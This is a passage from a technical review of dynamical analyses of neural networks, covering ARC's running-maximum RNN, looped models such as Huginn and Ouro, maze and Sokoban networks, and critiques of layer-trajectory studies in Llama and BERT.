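Leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. In the third row, units 6 and 7 differ by 0.7, the gap between 1.2 and 0.5, because the largest number arrived one step earlier. Unit 1 does the same for the number two steps before the latest.

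A dynamical analysis of units 2 and 4 agrees with this algebra if it accounts for which units are active. The weights between them form the matrix [[1, 1], [−1, −1]]. Unit 4 is off whenever the latest number is below the stored maximum, which makes the effective matrix [[1, 1], [0, 0]]. Its eigenvalues are 1 and 0, so the stored value persists. The full matrix alone would suggest that the pair loses all stored information within two steps, because both of its eigenvalues are 0 and its square is the zero matrix. The pair is a line attractor that resets when a larger number arrives. ARC didn't need eigenvalues to discover this, because the identity for ReLU covers both cases in one formula.

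### Where the weight-based account stops

ARC generalised the idea in a hand-built network with 22 units, which is 99% accurate. For each of the ten numbers, it computes the maximum of the other nine. The trained network has only 16 units, so it cannot be a copy of that design, and ARC could not match most of its units to units in the hand-built one. ARC's analysis used five sparsely connected units, but most of the other 11 have denser connections. The formulas are also approximate, and their errors are more significant for the more complex units.

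*AlgZoo* therefore gives no adequate estimate of the accuracy. The hand-built network shows that running maxima can solve the task, but an explanation of the trained network must also account for the 4.7% of sequences it gets wrong.

One reader's measurements support ARC's formulas. For units 1, 6, 7 and 8, this reader fitted the input that each receives from the other units as

a(δ) · M + b(δ) · max(S, 0),

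where M is the largest number so far, S is the second-largest and δ is how long ago the largest arrived. The fit accounted for 99.2% of the variance, though closer to 95% in some subsets of the data. ARC's formulas for units 1, 6 and 7 are special cases in which one coefficient is 1 and the other is 0. For example, unit 6 receives M unless the largest number has only just arrived, in which case it receives max(S, 0). Two independent approaches therefore gave consistent descriptions of these three units. The reader said that large parts of the network remained unexamined, including how it keeps track of the second-largest number's position.

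### Following two numbers through the network

Another reader, Martin Keane, focused on how the state encodes position. Keane simplified the inputs by setting all but the two largest numbers to zero. This raised the accuracy to 100% and made the network's oscillations much easier to see. Removing almost any unit reduced the accuracy sharply, so the densely connected units also matter.

With these inputs, the state follows a spiral through a low-dimensional part of state space. Because the state rotates, its angle can indicate how many steps ago a number was read. If it turned 30° per step, for instance, it would end at 90° for a number read three steps before the end and at 180° for one read six steps before the end. According to Keane, the output weights convert this angle, or phase, into scores for the ten positions.

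The network must also tell the larger number from the smaller one. Keane compared cases where the larger number comes first with cases where it comes second. The main spiral has the same shape in both, but the final states differ by an offset about a quarter as large. The offset is a term for the larger number's position minus the same kind of term for the smaller number's. It lowers the score of the larger number's position and raises the score of the smaller number's.

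The form of this offset is weak evidence of a special mechanism, because a linear network would produce the same form. The effects of the two numbers would add, so swapping them would change the final state by a term for one position minus a term for the other. But those terms would also make up the main spiral, so a linear network that raised the scores of both positions would favour the larger number. The offset that Keane found does not fit a linear network, because it favours the smaller number and its position-to-position correlation with the main spiral is only 0.04.

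### One linear map for each case

Keane then recorded which units were active at each step and found that the pattern was quite stable after a number arrived. For a known sequence of masks, the calculation becomes short:

1. Multiply the first number by a fixed vector, which depends on how many steps pass before the second number arrives.
2. Add the second number multiplied by the input weights, and apply the ReLU.
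3. Multiply the result by a single matrix, the product of the masked weight matrices for all the remaining steps.
4. Multiply by the output weights to get the ten scores.

The network has no bias terms, so doubling every input doubles every state and leaves the masks unchanged. The vector in step 1 is therefore the same for every positive first number, whatever its size. The matrix in step 3 is different for each pair of positions, and its properties depend strongly on which number comes first:

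| Property | Larger number first | Larger number second |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral radius (size of the largest eigenvalue) | 0.76 to 1.05 | 1.37 to 2.91 |
| Share of the variance in scores | 94–98% from the top three singular values | 87–93% from the top one |

Keane linked the difference between the two orders to a group of "comparator" units. When the larger number comes second, it switches them all off. When it comes first, a different set switches off for each gap between the two numbers.

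The spectral radii are easy to overinterpret, though, because eigenvalues describe what happens when the same matrix acts many times, and the network applies each of these matrices only once. A matrix with small eigenvalues can still amplify a signal. For example, the matrix for units 2 and 4 has two eigenvalues of 0 but can double the length of a vector when applied once. The matrices also cover different numbers of steps. Over six steps, a spectral radius of 1.37 would correspond to growth of only about 5% per step. The singular values are more informative here because they measure how much a matrix stretches vectors when applied once, and they indicate that only one to three directions matter for the scores.

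### Two numbers are not ten

The main weakness of this account is its choice of inputs, which leaves out the effects of the other eight numbers. The network makes no errors when those numbers are zero and is wrong 4.7% of the time when they are not, so the errors must come from those effects.

Those effects are too large to treat as small disturbances. In a sequence of ten standard Gaussian numbers, the largest is about 1.5 on average, the second-largest 1.0 and the third-largest 0.7, while the smallest is about −1.5. Under ARC's formula, unit 4 is active only when a number exceeds zero and all earlier numbers. Two positive numbers among eight zeros can produce 54 masks, or patterns of activity, in this unit over the ten steps, whereas ten arbitrary numbers can produce all 1,024. Masks that Keane recorded with two numbers may therefore not hold for ordinary inputs.

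Keane also observed most of these patterns by running the network, without deriving them from the weights. Hilton replied to the description of the spiral by asking for a mechanistic estimate of the accuracy, which would require deducing the correlations instead of measuring them. He added that the work seemed to be getting close. Keane responded with the masks and linear maps, but no accuracy estimate.

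In a 2026 overview of its research, ARC allows an estimator to run the network on chosen inputs, even random ones, as long as it doesn't assume that the remaining inputs behave in the same way. For sequences with two positive numbers and eight zeros, the dynamical account could probably meet this condition. There are 90 ways to place the larger and the smaller number, and because the network has no biases, only the ratio between the two numbers affects the answer. Someone could calculate the exact accuracy by following the masks as this ratio goes from 0 to 1 for each placement. With ten free numbers, the same method would have to cover the enormous number of regions that stopped the weight-based analysis.

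The two accounts are strongest on different parts of the network. For five units, ARC's algebra gives approximate formulas that hold for any sequence, but it does not explain how the final state encodes a position. The spiral is a possible explanation of that encoding and involves the densely connected units, but it applies only to artificially simple sequences.

### The challenge since January 2026

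*AlgZoo* ends with a challenge to estimate this network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does, and nobody is known to have met it. ARC's later successes have been with networks that have random weights. In May 2026, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* described a way to estimate the average output of such a network without running it. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method outperformed sampling at computational budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes reaching the same error with less than a hundredth of the operations.

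This method resembles a dynamical analysis in that it starts with the distribution of inputs and calculates how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer. It uses a Gaussian approximation and the most important deviations from it. ARC explains that different, more complicated deviations can become important in a trained network, and that the method would need some kind of advice about which ones to track. The running maximum in units 2 and 4 is an example of structure that training created and random weights would be unlikely to contain.

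ARC again used random networks in the public contest it launched in June 2026, explaining that good estimates for trained ones are difficult "even for tiny models". In its overview of the same year, ARC says that it does not fully understand any non-trivial problem of identifying structure and using it in an estimate, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag". ARC had reported some progress with trained two-layer networks in 2025, but the 432-parameter network applies its update ten times. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), the technical paper behind the May result, suggests that estimates for trained networks will probably require access to the training process. Neither ARC's analysis of the 432-parameter network nor Keane's used such access.

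## Models that apply the same block repeatedly

The 432-parameter network receives a new number at every step, so its state never has a chance to settle. Some models instead hold the input constant while they apply one block of layers to their state again and again:

s(i+1) = R(s(i), e),

where e is an encoding of the input, such as a maze or a prompt. Because R and e stay the same, the process can continue for any number of steps, and "fixed point" and "cycle" have an exact meaning for each maze or prompt, unlike in ordinary transformers, whose layers differ.

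### Measuring convergence

The simplest measurement is the step size, the distance between one state and the next. It falls to zero if the state converges, but a small step size does not prove convergence. Steps of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on shrink towards zero, yet their sum grows without limit.

Researchers also measure each state's distance to a late state, often the 128th, which stands in for the unknown limit. This distance is zero at that step by definition, even if the state drifts at a constant speed. The shape of the curve is more informative, because a converging state gets close early and stays close.

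Neither the step size nor the output is enough on its own to identify a cycle. The one-unit network h' = tanh(1.5h) converges to 0.86 or −0.86, but with a weight of −1.5 it ends up alternating between those two values. The step size then stays at 1.72, while an output that depends only on h² stays constant. A model's output can therefore stop changing while its state continues to change.

### Mazes

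Some maze-solving networks apply the same block repeatedly. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) compared two that earlier researchers had trained to mark the path through 9 × 9 mazes. DT-Net is a recurrent network trained to make progress from the state it reaches after a random number of steps. PI-Net is designed to compute its answer from a fixed point, and its training encourages it to reach the same result from different starting states.

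Knutson and colleagues ran both networks for 3,400 steps on 100 mazes of each size and kept the last 400 states. They then used topological data analysis, which treats each state as a point, links nearby points, and counts the clusters and loops that persist over a wide range of linking distances. A single cluster without a loop indicates a fixed point.

| Long-run behaviour (mazes out of 100) | DT-Net, 9 × 9 | DT-Net, 19 × 19 to 69 × 69 | PI-Net, every size |
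|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed point | 17 | 0 | 100 |
| Alternates between two points | 75 | 73–86 | 0 |
| Alternates between two loops | 4 | 14–25 | 0 |
| Other | 4 | 0–4 | 0 |

The topological analysis ignores the order of the states, so it is a static method by the shuffling test. Two clusters could mean that the state alternated between two places, or that it stayed in one place for 200 steps and then moved to another. In the two-point cycle that Knutson and colleagues plotted, the step size was constant and well above zero, which confirms that the state was alternating.

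DT-Net's cycles did not hurt its accuracy. Many states produce the same output image, and training penalizes only wrong images, so the network can move among states that give the right one without penalty. With 3,000 steps, DT-Net solved every test maze up to 99 × 99. PI-Net's accuracy dropped on mazes larger than 59 × 59 and was the same after 3,000 steps as after 1,000, because running a network longer cannot help once it has converged to a wrong answer.

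A model can therefore run far beyond its training length without reaching a fixed point, and reaching one does not guarantee a correct answer. Success on larger mazes also did not carry over to other changes. In training, the path always started at a dead end. When Knutson and colleagues allowed other starting positions, accuracy on 9 × 9 mazes fell from 100% to 72% for DT-Net and to 94% for PI-Net. Both networks failed on every maze with a loop because they included the loop in the path, and running them for more steps did not help.

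Knutson and colleagues compare DT-Net's behaviour on loops to dead-end filling, an algorithm that blocks off dead ends until only the path remains. Dead-end filling needs more rounds for a larger maze and never removes a loop, which fits both results, but it would not explain the trouble with starting positions.

### Planning in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network that learned the game by trial and error on 10 × 10 boards. The network applies three recurrent layers three times before each move. An earlier study found that showing it the first position ten times before it could move improved its solve rate by 4.7%. The input stays constant during those repetitions, and the network applies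 the same layers more times.

Earlier researchers had used probes to predict, from the network's state, where the boxes and the player would go many moves later. Following these predictions from step to step, they saw plans extend forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The plans changed fastest when the network paused before acting. These findings suggested that the network searches from both ends, but did not explain how it turns one version of a plan into the next.

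Taufeeque and colleagues found that explanation in the weights. The network's state has 96 channels, each with one number for every square of the board. In 59 of them, which they call path channels, a high number generally means that a box or the player will later leave that square in a particular direction. The weights between these channels do several things:

- Some copy activity from a square to its neighbour, which makes the planned path one square longer. Others let the path turn.
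- Obstacles produce negative activity, which the same weights carry back along the path and so erase it.
- Channels for different directions suppress one another at the same square, and the strongest wins.

Erasing what the path channels had carried over from the previous step lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels does not fully explain the difference. In a level with two equally good routes, removing the suppressing weights left both routes active. Overwriting the box channels changed the move as intended in 86.3% of cases, slightly more than the 82.5% for a probe.

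The network's preference for short routes is harder to find in the weights or a snapshot, because no channel represents the length of a path. The weights extend each path by only a few squares at a time, so the shorter route usually connects first and then suppresses the longer one. Taufeeque and colleagues confirmed this by using this timing to make the network choose the longer route.

They had to use activations to label the channels before they could interpret the weights. They could then use the weights to explain why the activations changed as they did. They tested this understanding by strengthening the path-extending weights by a factor of 1.4, which allowed the network to solve a 40 × 40 level. They call their account partial, and 21 channels have no label.

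### Which tokens converge in looped language models

Looped language models apply a block of layers several times for each token. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), Geiping, McLeish and colleagues trained Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters. It has two layers at the start, four in the repeated block and two at the end, so 32 loops give 132 layers in total. The state passed from one loop to the next starts as random noise, and the block receives the encoded prompt again at every loop. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Huginn solved none of the problems with one loop and 35% to 42% with 32, depending on how strict the scoring was about answer format.

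Geiping and colleagues plotted the distance between each token's state at each loop and its state after 128 loops. Many tokens converged, some more slowly than others. A few orbited, such as the "3" in a problem about a three-egg omelette, and a few "sliders" drifted steadily in one direction. The same patterns appeared from different random starting states. They suggested that the model might use orbits to help with arithmetic and sliders to count loops.

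Later measurements make these explanations less likely. If Huginn relied on orbits for arithmetic, orbits should be common in maths problems. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, classified every token in the GSM8K test problems and found that only 0.02% failed to reach a fixed point. The share was 0.14% with the long system prompt that Geiping and colleagues had used for their orbit plots, and 0.01% with a short prompt about mathematics.

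The exact percentages depend on thresholds that Blayney and colleagues chose by eye. Their algorithm counts a token as converged if at least 90% of its states have a cosine similarity of 0.95 or more with its last state. That allows an angle of up to 18 degrees, so small orbits could count as fixed points.

Whether the state is at a fixed point or in a cycle also depends on how often it is sampled. Suppose the block consists of layer f followed by layer g, and x is a fixed point of the whole block, so g(f(x)) = x. Between the layers, the state is y = f(x), and f(g(y)) = y, so y is a fixed point of the same loop started one layer later. The state is therefore constant when sampled once per loop but alternates between x and y when sampled after every layer. Blayney and colleagues found such cycles in most of the models they studied, and each layer's attention pattern also repeated from loop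 to loop.

The main exception was Ouro, a model that receives the prompt only once, before the first loop. It kept drifting for 128 loops even though its steps became small. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, compared eight models, including these:

| Model | Receives the prompt at every loop | Tokens whose state settles | Answer tokens decided in the first loop |
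|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | Yes | 98–100% | 33% |
| Parcae and Rec-OLMo | Yes | 98–100% | 76–89% |
| Ouro, 2.6 billion parameters | No | 93–96% | 76–89% |
| Ouro, 1.4 billion parameters | No | 10–19% | 76–89% |

They count a state as settled if its last steps are less than a quarter the size of its first. This is a weak test, especially for Ouro, which they ran for only six loops. The figure for the larger Ouro model may therefore reflect states whose steps shrink without approaching a fixed point.

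The last column shows the share of tokens for which the model's top choice never changed after the first loop. A model's answer can settle before its state does, as in the smaller Ouro model, where the top choice usually stays the same after the first loop while the state keeps changing. Harder problems did not take longer to settle. In every model, the share of settled tokens differed by less than three percentage points between the easiest and hardest levels of a mathematics benchmark.

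### What the loops compute

Some researchers hoped that each loop in a looped model would carry out a step of reasoning, as in a written chain of thought. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) looked for this in Huginn by tracking how highly the model ranked intermediate results and final answers at each loop. If Huginn reasoned in steps, the intermediate results should have peaked in rank before the final answers, but the paper found no clear separation in time between the two.

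*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) uses the prompt "Fact: The capital city of the country famous for sushi is" as an example. In Huginn, "Tokyo" is readable by the second or third loop and persists through all 16. In Ouro, each loop derives the answer again. Early answers that persist fit gradual refinement better than a sequence of separate steps, although an intermediate result may be present even if it can't be decoded.

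Tokens also influence one another as they converge. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) counts a Huginn token as converged once its state changes by less than 2% per loop, and reports that later tokens can converge before earlier ones. The fixed points of these later tokens must be approximate, because a token's state cannot stay exactly the same while the earlier states it depends on are still changing.

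If a model converges to a fixed point and every loop shrinks the remaining distance by the same factor, starting closer saves a predictable number of loops. For example, if the distance halves each time, starting at a quarter of the usual distance saves two loops. *FlyingStart* (2026) describes a learned method that uses the previous token's state to choose a better start for the next token in Huginn. The predicted saving was 1.8 loops per token, and the measured saving was 1.7.

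The learned part of the method matters because the previous token's state alone was no closer to the new fixed point than random noise. Yet Geiping and colleagues had reported that reusing that state directly saved one or two loops. They stopped looping when the output probabilities barely changed, which may not be when the state converges.

### Keeping the loop stable

Stability is easy to achieve, but a stable block can be useless. In the first attempt to train Huginn, the states of all the tokens became identical. In the second, the block stopped using its incoming state, so it reached its fixed point after one loop, and 32 loops were no better. The third attempt succeeded with a lower learning rate and a different arrangement of the normalization layers, which rescale the activations.

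Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, enforce stability more directly. They split the update into a linear part and the rest:

h(t+1) = A h(t) + B e + R(h(t), e).

Without R, the state grows indefinitely if A has an eigenvalue larger than 1 in magnitude. Adding the prompt to the state makes A the identity matrix, whose eigenvalues are exactly 1, while other designs leave A unconstrained. Among the training runs that Prairie and colleagues tracked, the failed ones had learned an eigenvalue of magnitude 1 or more. Parcae therefore uses a diagonal A with entries of the form exp(−Δ·exp(a)), where Δ is positive, so each entry lies between 0 and 1 for any learned value of a. Parcae trained successfully at all five learning rates tested, compared with two for a version that normalizes the state and one for the baseline.

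This constraint does not guarantee a single fixed point, because it does not restrict R. In the update h' = 0.5h + tanh(3h), the linear part has an eigenvalue of 0.5, but the full slope at zero is 3.5. The state moves away from zero and settles near 2 or −2. The constraint still prevents runaway growth here, because tanh is bounded.

Blayney and colleagues tested the effect on longer runs by replacing A with a single fixed number. They trained small models with at most 16 loops and ran them for up to 128. When the number was 0.25, prediction quality stayed the same beyond the training range. When it was 1, the state kept growing and predictions got worse. Existing models show a similar contrast. Olszowiec and colleagues ran the smaller Ouro model for six loops instead of the four used in training, and its accuracy at predicting the next word of a prompt fell from 60.5% to 58.0%. Huginn improved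 steadily up to the 16 loops they ran, though it averaged twice as many in training.

Receiving the prompt repeatedly also protects a model from damage to its state. Olszowiec and colleagues added noise at the start of the loop. Noise four times as large as the state made Ouro produce broken or unrelated text, while noise fifty times as large as the state barely affected Huginn and similar models. This is a harder test for Ouro, because its starting state is its only copy of the prompt, while Huginn normally starts from noise.

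Some designers now build models that are meant to reach a fixed point. *Solve the Loop* (2026) proposes repeating a block until each pass changes the state only slightly, instead of for a set number of loops. This stopping rule detects convergence, which does not guarantee a correct answer, as PI-Net's errors on large mazes illustrate. Blayney and colleagues consider it an open question whether convergence helps or restricts reasoning.

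### Turning an autoencoder into a loop

An analyst can also create a loop in a model that does not have one. An autoencoder has an encoder E, which compresses an image into a code, and a decoder D, which reconstructs the image. In normal use, each runs once. Fumero, Moschella and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models*, instead decode a code, encode the result and repeat:

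z(t+1) = E(D(z(t))).

Subtracting the old code from the new one gives an arrow at every point in the space of codes, and these arrows form a vector field. If the autoencoder reproduced every code perfectly, all the arrows would have zero length, so the field is a map of the model's errors. Its attractors are the codes that those errors push towards, not states that the model settles into when someone uses it.

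Attractors appear because training usually makes the map contractive near the training data, so it brings nearby codes closer together. If it did so everywhere, there would be only one attractor. Fumero and colleagues trained 30 autoencoders on small images, with codes of 2 to 512 numbers. When the codes had 16 numbers or fewer, the decoded attractors resembled individual training images, and the models were worse at reconstructing new ones. In this experiment, memorization came from too little capacity rather than too much. They also tracked a separate model during training, and its attractors increased from one to many as it got better at reconstructing new images.

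They also ran the autoencoder of the image generator Stable Diffusion repeatedly from 4,096 random codes and collected the attractors. Combinations of a few attractors reconstructed images from six datasets better than combinations of random directions. One can thus recover some information about images from the weights without any data, although random directions are a weak baseline.

The trajectories can also help detect unusual inputs. For a model trained on the ImageNet photo collection, Fumero and colleagues measured how far each image's trajectory stayed from the attractors of 2,000 training images. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the method wrongly accepted 26% to 30% of images from four other datasets. A nearest-neighbour method wrongly accepted 35% to 100%, but it is a weak baseline because it did worse than guessing on two of the datasets. The trajectory score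 also includes the starting code, so it is unclear how much the iteration itself contributes.

### Cycles in control policies

When a recurrent network controls an agent, the agent's actions affect the network's next input, so any cycle involves both the network and the environment. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of recurrent network on mazes and video games. Each agent repeated the same task over many episodes. They reset the environment after each episode but not the network's memory. Once the agent had adapted, the network's state followed a closed loop and returned to it after a disturbance to either the network or the environment.

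To measure stability, Li and colleagues ran pairs of simulations that differed by a tiny disturbance and calculated a finite-time Lyapunov exponent. The exponent was mostly negative for trained networks and positive for untrained ones, so training had made the combined system stable.

The loops are less surprising, since even a single unit with the update h' = 0.5h + x settles into a cycle between 4/3 and 2/3 if its input alternates between 1 and 0. An agent that repeats a task in the same way receives nearly periodic input, and Li and colleagues attribute the loops to this rhythm acting on a stable network. They also found that similar behaviours had similarly shaped loops, and suggest that this helps the networks adapt to new tasks. But similar behaviours also produce similar inputs, which could account for the resemblance. As a null model, one could feed the recorded inputs to a stable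 network that had not learned the task and compare the loops.

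## Measuring language models layer by layer

An ordinary language model passes a text through each of its layers once, so researchers who want a trajectory usually treat depth as time. The usual justification is that a layer looks like an Euler step. For the equation dx/dt = g(x), such a step goes from x to x + δg(x), where δ is the step size. The residual update has this form with δ = 1, but Euler's method follows the true solution closely only if the steps are small. For dx/dt = −x, starting at x = 1, the true value at time 1 is about 0.37. Ten steps of 0.1 give about 0.35, while a single step of 1 gives 0. Ordinary training doesn't keep a transformer's steps small or ensure that replacing one layer with two half-sized steps would give the same result.

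### What "attractor" can mean when every layer differs

A more serious problem is that each layer is a different map. Suppose one layer computes h' = 0.5h and the next computes h' = 0.5h + 5. The first has a fixed point at 0 and the second at 10. If the two layers alternated forever, the state would end up switching between about 3.3 and 6.7 instead of resting at either fixed point. In a transformer each layer acts only once, so the state can't settle into a cycle either.

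Both layers in this example halve the distance between any two states, so after 32 such layers, two states that started far apart would be almost identical. It therefore makes sense to ask whether trajectories approach one another in a model with finitely many different layers, but not whether they stay somewhere afterwards, because they end at the last layer.

The term "attractor" needs further definition before anyone can test for attractors in a language model. Researchers have used it to mean quite different things: the limit of an idealised model with infinitely many layers, a tendency to return after a disturbance, and a cluster of similar prompts at one layer.

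### Attention that gathers tokens together

Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues developed the idealised model in *The Emergence of Clusters in Self-Attention Dynamics* (2023) and *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (2024). They treat tokens as particles that attract one another. In the simplest version, each token is a point x_i on a sphere and moves along the sphere towards a weighted average of all the tokens. The weight that token i gives to token j is proportional to exp(β x_i · x_j), so similar tokens attract each other more, and β controls how strongly the weight depends on similarity.

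They proved that, when there are at least as many dimensions as tokens, almost every starting arrangement ends with all the tokens at a single point. This is an attractor in the strict sense, but it depends on several assumptions:

- The weights are the same at every layer, and depth is continuous and unlimited.
- The query, key and value matrices, which determine what tokens look for and pass on, are all the identity.
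- There are no MLPs.
- Every token can attend to every other, whereas in a model like Llama tokens only attend to earlier ones and themselves.

The case of two tokens shows how much depends on these assumptions. If the angle between them is θ, it shrinks at the rate

2 sin θ / (1 + exp(β(1 − cos θ))).

When two tokens are at a right angle and β = 1, the angle between them shrinks by about 31 degrees per unit of time. With β = 10, it shrinks by about 0.005 degrees, so after 32 units the tokens have barely moved. The theorem holds in both cases, but with β = 10 the network ends before the tokens reach the state it predicts. Changing the value matrix from the identity to minus the identity makes the tokens repel each other instead.

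A language model in which all tokens merged would also be useless, since it would make the same prediction at every position. The theory is better read as describing one effect that attention can have, which other parts of a real model may counteract.

### One model, 64 sublayers

In their 2025 study, Fernando and Guitchounts ran Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 passages of 100 to 500 characters from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each passage twice in each of the 32 layers, before attention and before the MLP. Each passage therefore gave a trajectory of 64 states, each made up of 4,096 numbers, which they call units.

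For most units, values at successive sublayers were correlated across passages. The correlations were above 0.8 even in the earliest layers and rose with depth, as did the cosine similarity between successive states. Attention changed the state less than the MLPs did. Activations also grew larger, and the distance the state moved per step was fairly constant at first, then increased, most steeply in the last third of the model.

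A random walk also produces the similarity and the growth, which they describe as surprises in a post about the work. If a state is the sum of t independent steps of equal size, its correlation with the next state is √(t/(t+1)), which is 0.82 after two steps, 0.95 after ten and 0.99 after 63. Its length grows in proportion to √t. The residual stream is by design a running total, and any process that keeps adding to a running total will look continuous.

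A walk with equal steps would not produce the increase in speed. One plausible reason for the increase is that each block of Llama receives a rescaled copy of the state, so as the state grows, later layers have to write larger updates to have the same effect.

Fernando and Guitchounts also report that the mutual information between successive values of a unit, which captures nonlinear as well as linear relationships, fell sharply in the early layers while the correlations rose. They suggest that the model transforms its representation there. The drop could also come from their formula, which, as printed, adds up probability densities without multiplying by the size of each cell. A value computed this way would shrink as activations grow, although true mutual information does not change when activations are rescaled.

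### Ten turns per unit

Their most striking result came from plotting each unit's activation against its gradient, meaning how fast the activation changed from sublayer to sublayer. The paths spiralled outwards. To count rotations, they added up the changes in direction between successive segments of each path and divided by a full turn. The average was 10.74 rotations over the 64 sublayers, compared with about zero when they shuffled the order of the layers 1,000 times for each unit. They describe the pattern as resembling unstable periodic orbits.

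But this kind of plot favours one direction of rotation whatever the data. The path moves right in the upper half, where the gradient is positive and the activation is rising, and left in the lower half, where the activation is falling. A series that rises and falls therefore tends to circle clockwise, as a pendulum does when its velocity is plotted against its position.

The size of the effect is also unremarkable. For a random walk with normally distributed steps, the expected number of turns can be calculated:

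| How the gradient is computed | Turns per step | Turns over 64 points |
|---|---|---|
| From the next value minus the present one | 0.13 | About 8 |
| From the values on either side | 0.18 | About 11 |

Fernando and Guitchounts do not specify which gradient they used, but 10.74 is very close to the second figure. The outward spiral also needs no special explanation, because later steps are larger, and a random walk would produce shifting centres of rotation.

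The shuffled control could not have revealed this. Shuffling the plotted points would make the average zero for any data, because every ordering is as likely as its reverse, and following a path backwards turns each left turn into a right turn. Shuffling the activations and recalculating the gradients would produce a series that still went up and down and still tended to turn clockwise. The near-zero result suggests that the control used the first method. Either way, shuffling destroys the continuity of the series along with any rotation, so it cannot separate the two.

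Neuroscientists had already debated this. *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* recounts how they replaced one shuffling procedure with another after concluding that earlier versions of the procedure destroyed the data instead of identifying trivial rotations. Fernando and Guitchounts left the rotations out of a later two-page version of their study.

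### Curves that appear in random walks

Trajectory plots usually show only the top two principal components, and this projection can also make noise look structured. In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) analyzed random walks with many more dimensions than steps.

In that situation the steps are almost perpendicular to one another, so the overlap between two positions depends only on how many steps they share. The particular steps drop out of the calculation, and every long walk gives the same answer. The variance along component k is proportional to 1/k², and its share of the total is

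6 / (π²k²).

The first principal component of the random walk therefore accounts for 61% of the variance and the second for 15%. Twelve components account for about 95%, even if the walk has 10,000 dimensions. Finding that two components capture three quarters of a trajectory's variance doesn't show that the trajectory is low-dimensional, because a random walk in which every step takes a new direction gives the same result.

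The shape is predictable too. At step t of n, the position along component k is proportional to cos(πkt/n). Because cos 2a = 2cos²a − 1, plotting the second component against the first gives a smooth parabola. Higher components give looping Lissajous curves. When Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the results matched the prediction very closely. In *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) make the broader point to neuroscientists that PCA optimises a particular statistic, which may not agree with the most intuitive explanation.

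A single pass through Llama meets the condition, with 64 states in 4,096 dimensions. Fernando and Guitchounts' plots are a more complicated case because they applied PCA to all 1,000 passages together and found that the passages followed a consistent path. Independent random walks would not do that, but the consistency requires only that each layer add a similar vector to every text. If those shared vectors pointed in unrelated directions, the common path would still be an arch. Subtracting the average trajectory first would help show what the model does with a particular text.

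### Moving the state somewhere else

A more direct way to test for an attractor is to move the state and see whether it comes back. Fernando and Guitchounts laid a grid, typically 10 by 10, over the plane of the top two components. They converted each grid point into a full state, inserted it before attention at a chosen layer, and drew arrows showing where it went over the next 12 sublayers. They used one prompt, "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that."

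Their accounts of the result differ. The abstract of the 2025 preprint describes attractor-like dynamics in the lower layers, but the results section reports that recovery was best after disturbances at layers 7, 15 and 23, in the middle of the model, and highly variable after those at layers 0 and 31. In the two-page version, states at layers 0 and 7 move back towards where they started, while later layers have systematic flows that lead elsewhere. According to the post, too, mostly the earlier layers pull the state back, but no trajectory had returned to its normal course by the end of the model.

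Only layer 7 appears on the favourable side in both versions. Layer 31 could hardly have shown recovery, since it is the last layer and at most two updates remain.

The inserted states are also far from those that occur in normal use. Converting a point in a plane back into 4,096 numbers sets the value along every direction outside the plane to its average, which removes nearly everything specific to the prompt. Fernando and Guitchounts acknowledge that inserting such states may not show how the model responds to subtler changes.

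The failure to return doesn't rule out a pull. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also analysed a walk in which every step first moves the state a fraction α of the way back to a centre and then adds noise. In high dimensions this walk never reaches the centre but stays about 1/√(α(2−α)) step lengths away, which is 2.3 for α = 0.1. A better test would measure whether the distance between the disturbed and undisturbed trajectories shrinks, over many prompts and with disturbances of realistic size.

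### Straight lines, bends and zigzags

In *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures*, Di Sipio, Diaz-Rodriguez and Serrano (2025) compared layer trajectories with a random process. They proposed an analogy with general relativity in which attention bends the paths of tokens. For one noun or verb from each of 100 sentences, they measured the angle between successive steps and divided the path's total length by the straight-line distance between its ends. Their null model kept each step's length but randomized its direction.

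| Model | Angles measured | Below 80° | Above 100° | Length ratio | Length ratio in null model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilRoBERTa | 500 | 193 | 0 | 3.73 | 2.28 |
| BERT base | 1,100 | 25 | 20 | 5.29 | 3.42 |
| DeBERTa base | 1,100 | 21 | 236 | 2.71 | 2.63 |
| BERT large | 2,300 | 527 | 106 | 10.07 | 4.72 |

In the null model, almost every angle was between 80° and 100°, because random directions in hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. BERT base was similar, with 96% of its angles in that range. The larger model differed from the null model much more.

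However, the null model is a weak baseline. A random walk of n equal steps has a length ratio of √n, or 4.9 for 24 steps, because nothing limits how far it drifts. BERT and related models limit drift by rescaling the state to a roughly standard size after every block. A random walk that moves 10% of the way back to a centre at each step has a ratio of about 7.9 after 24 steps, without any learned bends. Random directions also spread evenly over all dimensions, while real updates may favour a few. If the steps varied mainly within 30 directions, about a third of the angles would fall outside the range by chance, compared with 28% in BERT large.

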